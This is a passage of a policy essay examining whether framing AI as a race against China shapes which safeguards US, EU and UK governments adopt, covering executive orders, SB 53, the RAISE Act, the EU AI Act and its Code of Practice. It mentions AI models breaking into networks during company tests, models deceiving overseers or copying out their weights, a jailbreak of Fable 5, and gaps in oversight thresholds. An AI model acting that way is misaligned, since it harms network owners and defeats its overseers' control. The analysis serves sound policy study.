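They found that policies rarely serve a single goal. Even the 20 policies chosen to represent safety scored slightly higher on national security (about 55 on average) than on safety (about 53). Across all 91 entries, the published scores for the two goals have a correlation of about 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 that they are unrelated. These scores appear to show no trade-off between national security and safety.

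That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Both rubrics contain cybersecurity, so some overlap is built in. The third step also favours long documents, because each extra passage gives every line another chance of a good match. Colorado's AI Act, which is mainly about discrimination by automated systems, scored 56.7 on national security, higher than most of the national security policies. It also scored higher on antitrust than the EU's Digital Markets Act, whose whole subject is antitrust. Among the 20 safety policies alone, the correlation between the two scores is almost zero.

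| Policy | National security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| International standard for managing AI systems | 52.7 | 61.8 |
| EU AI Act | 51.6 | 58.1 |
| AI provisions of the 2026 US defence act | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| 2025 Action Plan: secure-by-design AI | 61.5 | 55.8 |
| 2025 Action Plan: biosecurity | 54.4 | 47.1 |
| 2025 Action Plan: interpretability | 52.4 | 45.6 |
| 2025 Action Plan: evaluations | 47.2 | 48.5 |

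The entries from Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan fit the claim better. Carvão and colleagues filed seven of its items under safety, and all seven scored higher on national security than on safety, by about 8 points on average. Only 4 of the other 13 safety policies scored higher on national security. On six of the seven items, cybersecurity scored highest in the safety rubric, ahead of testing and human oversight, so "safety" in that plan seems to have meant mostly protection against attackers.

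Two other items in the plan, interpretability research and building better evaluations, complicate this. Both are closer to system-directed safeguards than most of the seven, and Carvão and colleagues classified both as industrial policy. The interpretability item scored higher on national security than on safety. If the score is right, the administration used the language of national security to propose research into how models work, rather than neglecting that research.

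I would not lean hard on an 8-point gap, though.

The list of 91 includes SB 53 twice, under safety and under industrial policy, with safety scores of 55.28 and 43.87. Three different export-control texts have identical scores on every line of the national security rubric in one table but different totals in another. Errors of that size could produce the gap or hide a larger one.

Commercial chatbots produced different results when Carvão and colleagues asked them to apply the same rubrics to five of the policies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored Colorado's act at 1 on national security and 45 on safety, SB 53 at 8 and 63, and Trump's order on exporting American AI at 33 and 4. Only the AI provisions of the defence act scored well on both, at 56 and 46. These scores suggest that most policies address either national security or safety, but that a defence bill can address both. The researchers chose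 the five as clear examples of their categories, which makes a sharp split more likely.

All these scores measure what a text is about, not what it requires. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that a clause exempting companies from testing can match the testing line as well as a clause imposing it. That matters a good deal here because someone who blames adversaries to argue against testing has to mention testing.

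### Who tells the story of a race

Word counts do not show where officials get their language. *When the Chips are Down*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, examines how technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China between 2017 and 2025. One of the co-authors described the findings in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The race story is a kind of adversary framing in which the danger is a rival state building the best models first, rather than misuse.

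Companies began warning about Chinese competition in AI early, often when they wanted something from government. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, during a privacy scandal at Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a Californian bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release.

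SB 1047 is the clearest case of someone citing an outside adversary to oppose a safeguard directed at AI systems, though the argument may not have worked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size rather than their use. A year later he signed SB 53.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. He reads what the leading companies told the US government when it asked for advice on the 2025 Action Plan:

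- OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in their place.
- Google described a "global AI competition" and asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models.
- Amazon said that open markets served national security best.
- Anthropic warned of China's progress and wanted fewer barriers to rapid deployment. It also wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

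Anthropic's answer only partly fits the pattern, because it cited China to argue for more testing. Abiri also notes that Democrats in Congress tended to say that good guardrails would help America lead. He himself argues for regulation on security grounds, saying that deregulation gives adversaries dangerous capabilities. His article is a legal argument based on selected quotations, so it shows that companies made these arguments but not how often they made them, or how often they lobbied against rules without mentioning China.

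Others doubt that the race is real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer passage, which places the actual race among companies based mostly in the United States. But whether China is racing is a separate question from whether talk of a race weakens safeguards, because such talk can change policy or leave it unchanged whether or not it is accurate.

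Companies may not be the main source of the US-China rivalry narrative. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, puts more weight on state actors and policy pundits, who see AI as key to national security and ideological competition. The British International Studies Association published a comparison of three cases in which the American narrative centres on keeping a lead over China. The two explanations could both be right, because Transformer describes people moving between companies, research centres and government, which blurs the line between industry and state. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder funded two of the research centres it names as influences on Biden's policy.

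### Same enemy, different safeguards

Two US administrations named China as the rival in the AI race but chose different policies, which provides a rough test of the claim. Biden officials, fearing that China would reach artificial general intelligence first, restricted its access to advanced chips. The administration also issued the 2023 executive order on AI, which imposed reporting duties. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and his adviser David Sacks said it had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

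Even the safeguards aimed at outsiders moved in different directions. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls misguided. The government later let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China with conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites this as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. So naming China did not determine whether the government restricted chips or made developers report their tests. The administration's wider view of regulation seems to have mattered more.

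Adversary framing may still have affected policy in ways that a comparison of two presidents would not show. Describing AI as a race may have made it easier for Trump to defend a decision he already wanted to make, and may have led some members of Congress to drop safety bills.

Language studies canneasily show whether blaming an adversary changes safeguards, because they compare finished texts, which do not show whether the words or the measures came first. Altman's and Zuckerberg's appeals suggest that people sometimes want money or lighter rules before they invoke an enemy. A better test would follow a single agency whose legal mandate stayed the same while its vocabulary changed, and compare its tests and staffing before and after. Drafts would also help. If officials added a reference to an enemy and then removed a duty to test models, the order of those edits would be better evidence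 than any word count of the final version.

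## What United States orders, laws and bills require

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of his June 2026 order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The signed order gives it up to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also routes advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian standards agency, through the Secretary of Commerce.

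Trump blamed the delay on competition with China, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as Axios reported in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One Axios source said the reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks persuaded the White House to shelve the draft, though PYMNTS noted that Musk disputed having pressed for this. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary tests, according to Fortune (2026).

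These edits fit only part of the claim. An argument about a rival state seems to have cut the government's time with each new model by two-thirds, but it did not change what the government would test for. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the versions nearly identical and described the same planned test of AI capabilities in both. So officials had probably settled on a narrow test before anyone cited China as a reason to oppose the order. The shorter window could still weaken protection against system failure, because studying how a model behaves when it appears to be unmonitored probably takes longer than scoring its hacking ability.

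### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The table sorts each directive in the order, as printed in the Federal Register, by what the measure acts on.

| Section | What officials must do | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a), 2(b) | Prioritise the cyber defence of national security and military systems | Two-purpose | A well-defended network resists criminals and stray AI agents alike. |
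| 2(c) | Issue cyber directives to civilian agencies, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive tools | Two-purpose | As above. |
| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes patches | Two-purpose | A patch shuts out every intruder. |
| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | Two-purpose | As above. |
| 2(f) | Expand the hiring of cyber specialists | Two-purpose | They defend against any intruder. |
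| 3(a) | Build a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold | Two-purpose | Hacking ability matters whether a criminal or an error directs it. |
| 3(b)(i) | Let developers ask whether a model crosses the threshold | Two-purpose | This depends on the same test. |
| 3(b)(ii) | Arrange voluntary access for up to 30 days | Two-purpose | Officials could look for criminal uses or for unwanted behaviour. |
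| 3(b)(iii) | Choose, with developers, the trusted partners who get early access | Outsider-directed | Officials sort people by trustworthiness. |
| 3(c) | Create no compulsory licence under this section | Not a safeguard | It limits action on both kinds of harm. |
| 4 | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Outsider-directed | A prosecutor needs an offender. |

Of the ten rows that contain a safeguard, eight are two-purpose and two are outsider-directed. If the rows were sorted by stated purpose, seven would be outsider-directed and three two-purpose, because Trump wrote of "external threats" and the five rows on cyber defence would change category. Under either method, no safeguard is system-directed, and no clause requires anyone to check whether a model deceives its overseers or can be shut down.

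The access clause gives officials more freedom than the other clauses. Trump did not limit what they may examine during the 30 days, so an agency could use the time to study a model's unwanted behaviour. That is less likely because officials get access only to models that cross the hacking threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones do. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, leads the evaluation of commercial AI. Developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and the public cannot comment on the criteria.

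The 30 days also come just before a developer releases a model to outside partners. A developer can use a model in-house for months before that release, and the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins happened during the companies' own tests.

The prosecution clause is more relevant to system failure than its heading, "Protection Against Criminal Actors", suggests. It covers people who employ AI agents to gain unlawful access to data. Ropes & Gray advise companies to check whether their agents could exceed their permitted access, which gives honest firms a reason to restrain their own software. But the order adds no new offence, and the main computer-crime statute generally requires intent, so a firm whose agent entered another party's network by mistake would be hard to prosecute.

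Funding is another weak point. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for clearinghouse funds in its 2027 budget request. The service, which has no stake in the argument, also sees the order as continuing an apparent move from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to protecting AI from external threats. Critics describe the same shift, but the service does not say what caused it.

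The White House kept the framework it completed in August secret, but people briefed on the text told Axios that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Leaving out open models, which anyone can download, is odd if fear of outsiders drives the policy. A terrorist can strip the safeguards from an open model on a private computer, while a closed model's developer can monitor how customers use it. Commercial pressure or the greater capability of closed models may explain the choice better.

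In September Axios wrote that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release. Incident reporting helps protect against both criminals and faults, so its absence weakens both protections.

### How each text singles out a model

President Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied its main reporting duties to "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

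- making it much easier for non-experts to build or use CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically in powerful cyberattacks;
- evading "human control or oversight" by deceiving people or hiding what the model is doing.

The last example describes loss of control without using the term. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his own 2026 order singles out models by cyber capability alone. Biden's definition could have covered both a highly skilled hacking model that follows instructions and a mediocre one that regularly conceals its actions from the people supervising it. The 2026 test would cover only the first.

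Biden's definition fits the claim poorly because it was built around security but included evasion of human control. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank that studies defence, described all three of the definition's examples as potential national security risks. Biden also used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results. Until official testing guidance was ready, the reports had to cover any tests on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, which a model might do without any hostile user.

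The same order also included measures aimed at outsiders. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, and requiring resellers abroad to check customers' identities. He invoked an existing national emergency over foreign hackers for these rules, so the order used security law for both kinds of safeguard.

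In practice, the reporting duty depended mostly on computing power. Until officials wrote better criteria, it applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days.

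A threshold like this is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that national security risks don't grow in proportion to the computing power behind the largest language models, because adversaries can get weapon-related abilities from smaller systems built for one task, using specialised data, efficient methods and ordinary hardware.

More efficient methods can let developers build equally dangerous models without having to report them. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today, twice the reporting threshold, and the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. After one year the ability takes about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is already below the threshold. After three years it takes about 7.4 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth of the threshold.

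*The LLM Mirage*, which is about weapons, argues that thresholds let hostile people through. Thresholds can miss system failures for the same reason, since a small model can also deceive its operators. The classified hacking test avoids this problem by measuring an ability directly, but it covers only hacking. The paper adds that governments easily renegotiate thresholds as their priorities change when nobody has settled what counts as weaponising AI. For example, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, extending export controls to model weights, and the Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing it.

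### Security documents that reach the system itself

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration recommended a research programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, would lead it with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the government's AI testing office. Interpretability and control are system-directed. The plan justified the research on military grounds, since developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI hard to rely on in defence. The plan also proposed outsider-directed measures, such as customer screening for firms that sell synthetic DNA and location checks on exported chips. It is a list of recommendations and did not itself provide money.

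*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days after the June order, is a stronger counterexample. In it, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to secure an advantage "against any and all adversaries" and to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. Agencies must prioritise research on all four qualities, and the definition of AI incident response covers technical malfunctions as well as attacks.

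So adversary framing coexisted with safeguards directed at AI systems themselves, at least where the government was the user, because generals who depend on an AI system want it to obey. The memorandum does not extend this protection to the public. Nobody has to show that a model sold to hospitals is steerable, and the research depends on available funds.

The memorandum also requires agencies to keep control of AI systems that American forces depend on, by ensuring that no company or adversary can disable or materially change them without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers if a supplier withdraws in wartime. It also means that a developer who discovered a dangerous fault would need the government's approval before switching the system off.

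### State laws that name loss of control

California and New York have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

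Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks, including those from models they use only in-house. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include cases where a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

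These duties have high thresholds. A model that broke into strangers' networks without hiding it or injuring anyone, as Anthropic's models did, would probably not trigger the clauses on deception and loss of control. Even when a statute names a danger, the authorities may not learn of milder cases.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. The version first passed counted as a safety incident a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The same list included theft of a model's weights and malicious use. One reporting duty therefore covered both hostile people and faulty systems, so a developer did not have to know the cause before reporting. The agreed changes give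 developers 72 hours to report.

The White House has worked against state AI laws in general. In an executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump tied American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains". He described a race with adversaries that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation, and told federal agencies to challenge state laws. The order therefore contains both talk of adversaries and an attack on rules that include system-directed safeguards. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and most state AI laws concern matters such as discrimination and deepfakes rather than loss of control.

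### Measures aimed at foreign actors

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Proposals to keep Chinese models out of government are also aimed at outsiders. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI made by companies in countries such as China, with exceptions for research and other purposes.

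Such a ban would exclude a Chinese model even if it had passed every test, and would do nothing about flaws in American models. The AI Action Plan instead asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. This evaluation tests how a system behaves, but officials chose it because of who built the system.

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to require an American company, Anthropic, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the order that ruled out compulsory licences under its testing section. Lutnick's requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would have to switch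 off both models for every customer to comply.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood the immediate cause to be a jailbreak, a way around the safeguard against using Fable 5 to find software flaws. The company said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. A jailbreak requires someone who wants to misuse the model, so this was still a misuse case. But the trouble began with a weakness in an American product, while the official document described a danger from foreign military intelligence.

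The law partly explains that description. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick cited:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Reuters quoted an expert who said that the department had never used this power before.
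2. An export regulation lets the department demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern.

An official who wanted to rely on that regulation had to name a foreign military user, even if something else worried him more. In this case the choice of legal tool may have led to the adversary framing, not the other way around, as critics claim.

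The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. In three earlier opinions, the department had told companies that using software remotely over the internet was not an export, and a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still pending in Congress. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn them. Representative Sam Liccardo questioned the department in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

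The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. On its face, the duty to report malicious activity would not cover a model that misbehaved on its own.

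### Whether federal powers explain the pattern

Federal action may look directed at adversaries because of the powers a president holds. A president who wants to act quickly without a new statute can use export controls, emergency powers, defence contracts and intelligence agencies, and Congress designed most of these with foreign threats in mind. States have no foreign policy and legislate to protect their residents from harm, whoever or whatever causes it. If so, this difference in tools explains why California named loss of control and the June order did not.

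The Commerce letter is the strongest evidence for this explanation, since the regulation Lutnick invoked practically required him to name the enemy he did. Biden's 2023 order counts against it, because it used a defence statute to make companies report tests for self-replication, which suggests that a president's existing powers can cover system failure. However, Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the statute's scope.

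The June 2026 order also counts against that explanation. Its testing scheme is voluntary, and a government needs very little legal power to invite companies to take a test. Trump could have asked companies to submit models for deception tests on the same terms as hacking tests, so neither a lack of legal power nor his dislike of compulsory rules explains why he did not.

Two other explanations remain. Officials may have been responding to the evidence, because hacking was the most visible danger in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic held back an earlier Mythos model over its hacking abilities. The choice of agencies may also have mattered. Trump's order put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency in charge of designing the scheme. This fits the mechanism in which security agencies take charge, but it doesn't show that they were chosen because of language about adversaries.

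Congress has less excuse than the president for not regulating ordinary defects in AI, since it already regulates them in aircraft and medicines and its power over commerce is broad enough to cover AI. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme covering loss of control as well as use by adversaries. The Congressional Research Service points to other proposals that would require evaluations before release, including the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025. By the end of June 2026 Congress had passed none of them.

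## What European Union law and United Kingdom policy require

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for risks of loss of control as well as misuse, and to reduce the risks they find. Congress has not passed a law of this kind. In 2024 the British government promised a law on such models, but it has not introduced one. The EU and Britain are worth comparing because they have very different legal powers over defence.

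### A law that starts from the product

The AI Act takes the same approach as EU rules that require manufacturers to show that lifts, toys and medical devices are safe before selling them. Legislators based it mainly on the EU's power to regulate its single market. It places the most duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They must manage risks from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

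"Misuse" has a wider meaning here than in security policy. It covers any unintended use that ordinary human behaviour might lead to, with or without malice. For example, staff at a busy clinic might use an appointment-booking tool to decide which patients are most urgent, and a maker who could have foreseen this must plan for it. Makers of high-risk systems must also let a human overseer halt the system with a stop button or something similar. This system-directed safeguard works whether the problem began with a criminal, a careless operator or a bug.

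Legislators added the rules for the most advanced general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

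Public security is one item on that list, and the definition does not depend on who causes the harm. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, "unintended issues of control" over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. Weapons development is misuse, and problems of control are system failures. Disinformation can be either, since a propagandist may use a model to produce it or a model may simply repeat falsehoods.

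The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold that Biden and California chose. In the earlier example, the computation needed for a dangerous ability fell by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the lower threshold would keep covering models with that ability for about two years longer than the higher one (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1). The Commission can also change the threshold or designate a smaller model with an equivalent impact.

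Developers of these models have four extra duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying deliberately to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from intruders.

Reporting and protection are two-purpose safeguards. Evaluation could fall into any of the three kinds, depending on what the developer looks for.

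### What the Act leaves out

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military systems, and member states' governments widened the exemption during the negotiations. Security arguments therefore narrowed the law by exempting governments' own systems, but commercial developers' duties did not shift towards guarding against outsiders.

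EU law is almost the reverse of American policy. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 requires controllable AI only in defence and intelligence agencies, whereas the EU's duties cover commercial developers and exempt military use. Because the exemption applies only to AI used exclusively for military purposes, a developer that sells the same model to a defence ministry and to the public still has to meet the duties for that model.

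Another exclusion matters more for loss of control. The Act covers only models placed on the EU market, not those that developers use for research or prototyping beforehand, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins happened at that stage. The exclusion is limited, because a developer that later sells a model must also assess risks from its development, and the Commission counts a model's life cycle from the start of its main training run. But a company that built a model only to speed up its own research would probably have none of these duties.

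### The risks that every signatory must assess

The Act states its duties in general terms. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spelled them out in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure in which a developer identifies the risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the process until they are.

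The chapter names four risks that every signatory must put through this procedure.

| Risk | What the developer must assess | Kind of test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Whether the model makes weapons much easier to build or use | Mainly outsider-directed | Someone must want the weapon, although the definition also mentions accidents. |
| Loss of control | Whether people could become unable to direct, change or shut down the model | System-directed | The causes listed include deception, self-replication and resistance to new goals. |
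| Cyber offence | Whether the model makes large, sophisticated attacks easier | Two-purpose | A model that can attack networks may do so for a criminal or in error. |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Two-purpose | A propagandist could direct it, or a model could mislead people unprompted. |

The definitions of the CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks all refer to "enabling" something, which suggests a person who wants to do it. On that reading, even Europe's Code lists three misuse risks and only one risk of loss of control. By including loss of control, the Code still goes well beyond Trump's June order, which provides for testing only of hacking ability. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, notes that signatories must also consider other risks to public health, safety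 and fundamental rights.

Signatories must examine a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (the tools and access it has). These match Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control.

The Code's protections address both human adversaries and risks from the model itself. Its examples include filtering requests and answers, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and opening access in stages, all of which work mainly against hostile users. Signatories must also secure a model's weights against thieves, disloyal staff, and the model copying itself out. They must normally bring in independent evaluators. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, whether a spy took the weights or the model sent them out itself.

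A duty to reduce loss of control can only work as well as the available methods. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Code requires signatories to have these frameworks, and large developers in California must publish theirs. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Stelling and colleagues called the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because companies mostly described open research questions instead of protections.

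The scores measure what companies had written down, and some may do more than they write. Even so, the finding offers an explanation for the neglect of loss of control that doesn't involve outside adversaries. A law can require developers to use the best available methods, but those methods are still limited for loss of control. A government that wanted to fix this would have to pay for research as well as write rules.

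By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The big Chinese developers had not signed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

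### How competitiveness changed the European rules

The Code became narrower as the experts wrote it. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every developer would have to assess. In the final version, discrimination is a risk to consider, not a mandatory one. Discrimination is usually a system failure with no adversary behind it, since a model can learn to treat groups unfairly without anyone wanting it to. Loss of control, the risk that most resembles an adversary because the model resists control, remained mandatory. This fits the suggestion that security language disadvantages everyday errors more than loss of control, though the experts may have thought that existing discrimination law covered the problem.

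A larger change came through the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were late and that European firms needed relief from red tape. EU legislators adopted the AI part in the summer of 2026. It moved the duties on most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay covers some of the EU's clearest system-directed rules, including the stop button, and legislators did not need to blame an adversary to delay them.

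The omnibus had less effect on the rules for the most capable models. The official text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows no change from the omnibus, and the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

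In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them. But a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, will let people injured by defective AI products claim compensation without proving negligence.

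### The British bill that never arrived

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the promise in softer terms. Ministers then delayed the planned bill. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about new measures on AI risk in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), but they did not include a frontier AI bill. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

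Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the UK government was struggling to agree how far its AI rules should go and which risks they should address. On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*).

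Reynolds was worried about losing suppliers, not about an attacker, and there is some evidence for that worry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no law on frontier models, so the AI Act cannot explain the first seven points of the EU's figure. Other EU rules, such as those on competition, may account for some of the remaining four.

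Several existing laws cover AI in Britain, including those on data protection, competition, equality and online safety, which Narayan listed in the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that the government had concentrated on growth, and that its steps to reduce risk were "especially around national security". The committee found no single body that co-ordinates AI regulation, so people harmed by AI can be left without a remedy. This is the strongest British evidence for the claim that blaming outside adversaries affects which safeguards governments build, because national security received attention while gaps between regulators left everyday harms unaddressed.

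Britain's National Security Strategy of June 2025 focuses mainly on hostile states and treats AI chiefly as a technology in which the country needs strength of its own. It sets priorities for government but places no duty on developers.

Criminal law deals with the people who abuse AI. In 2025 the UK Parliament made it an offence to create sexual images of an adult without consent, including with AI, and ministers proposed another offence for making or possessing AI tools designed to produce images of child abuse. The Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes hacking a crime only if the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. Like its American counterpart, it would therefore probably not apply to a company whose AI agent accessed a system without authorisation by mistake.

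### Loss of control enters a cyber security bill

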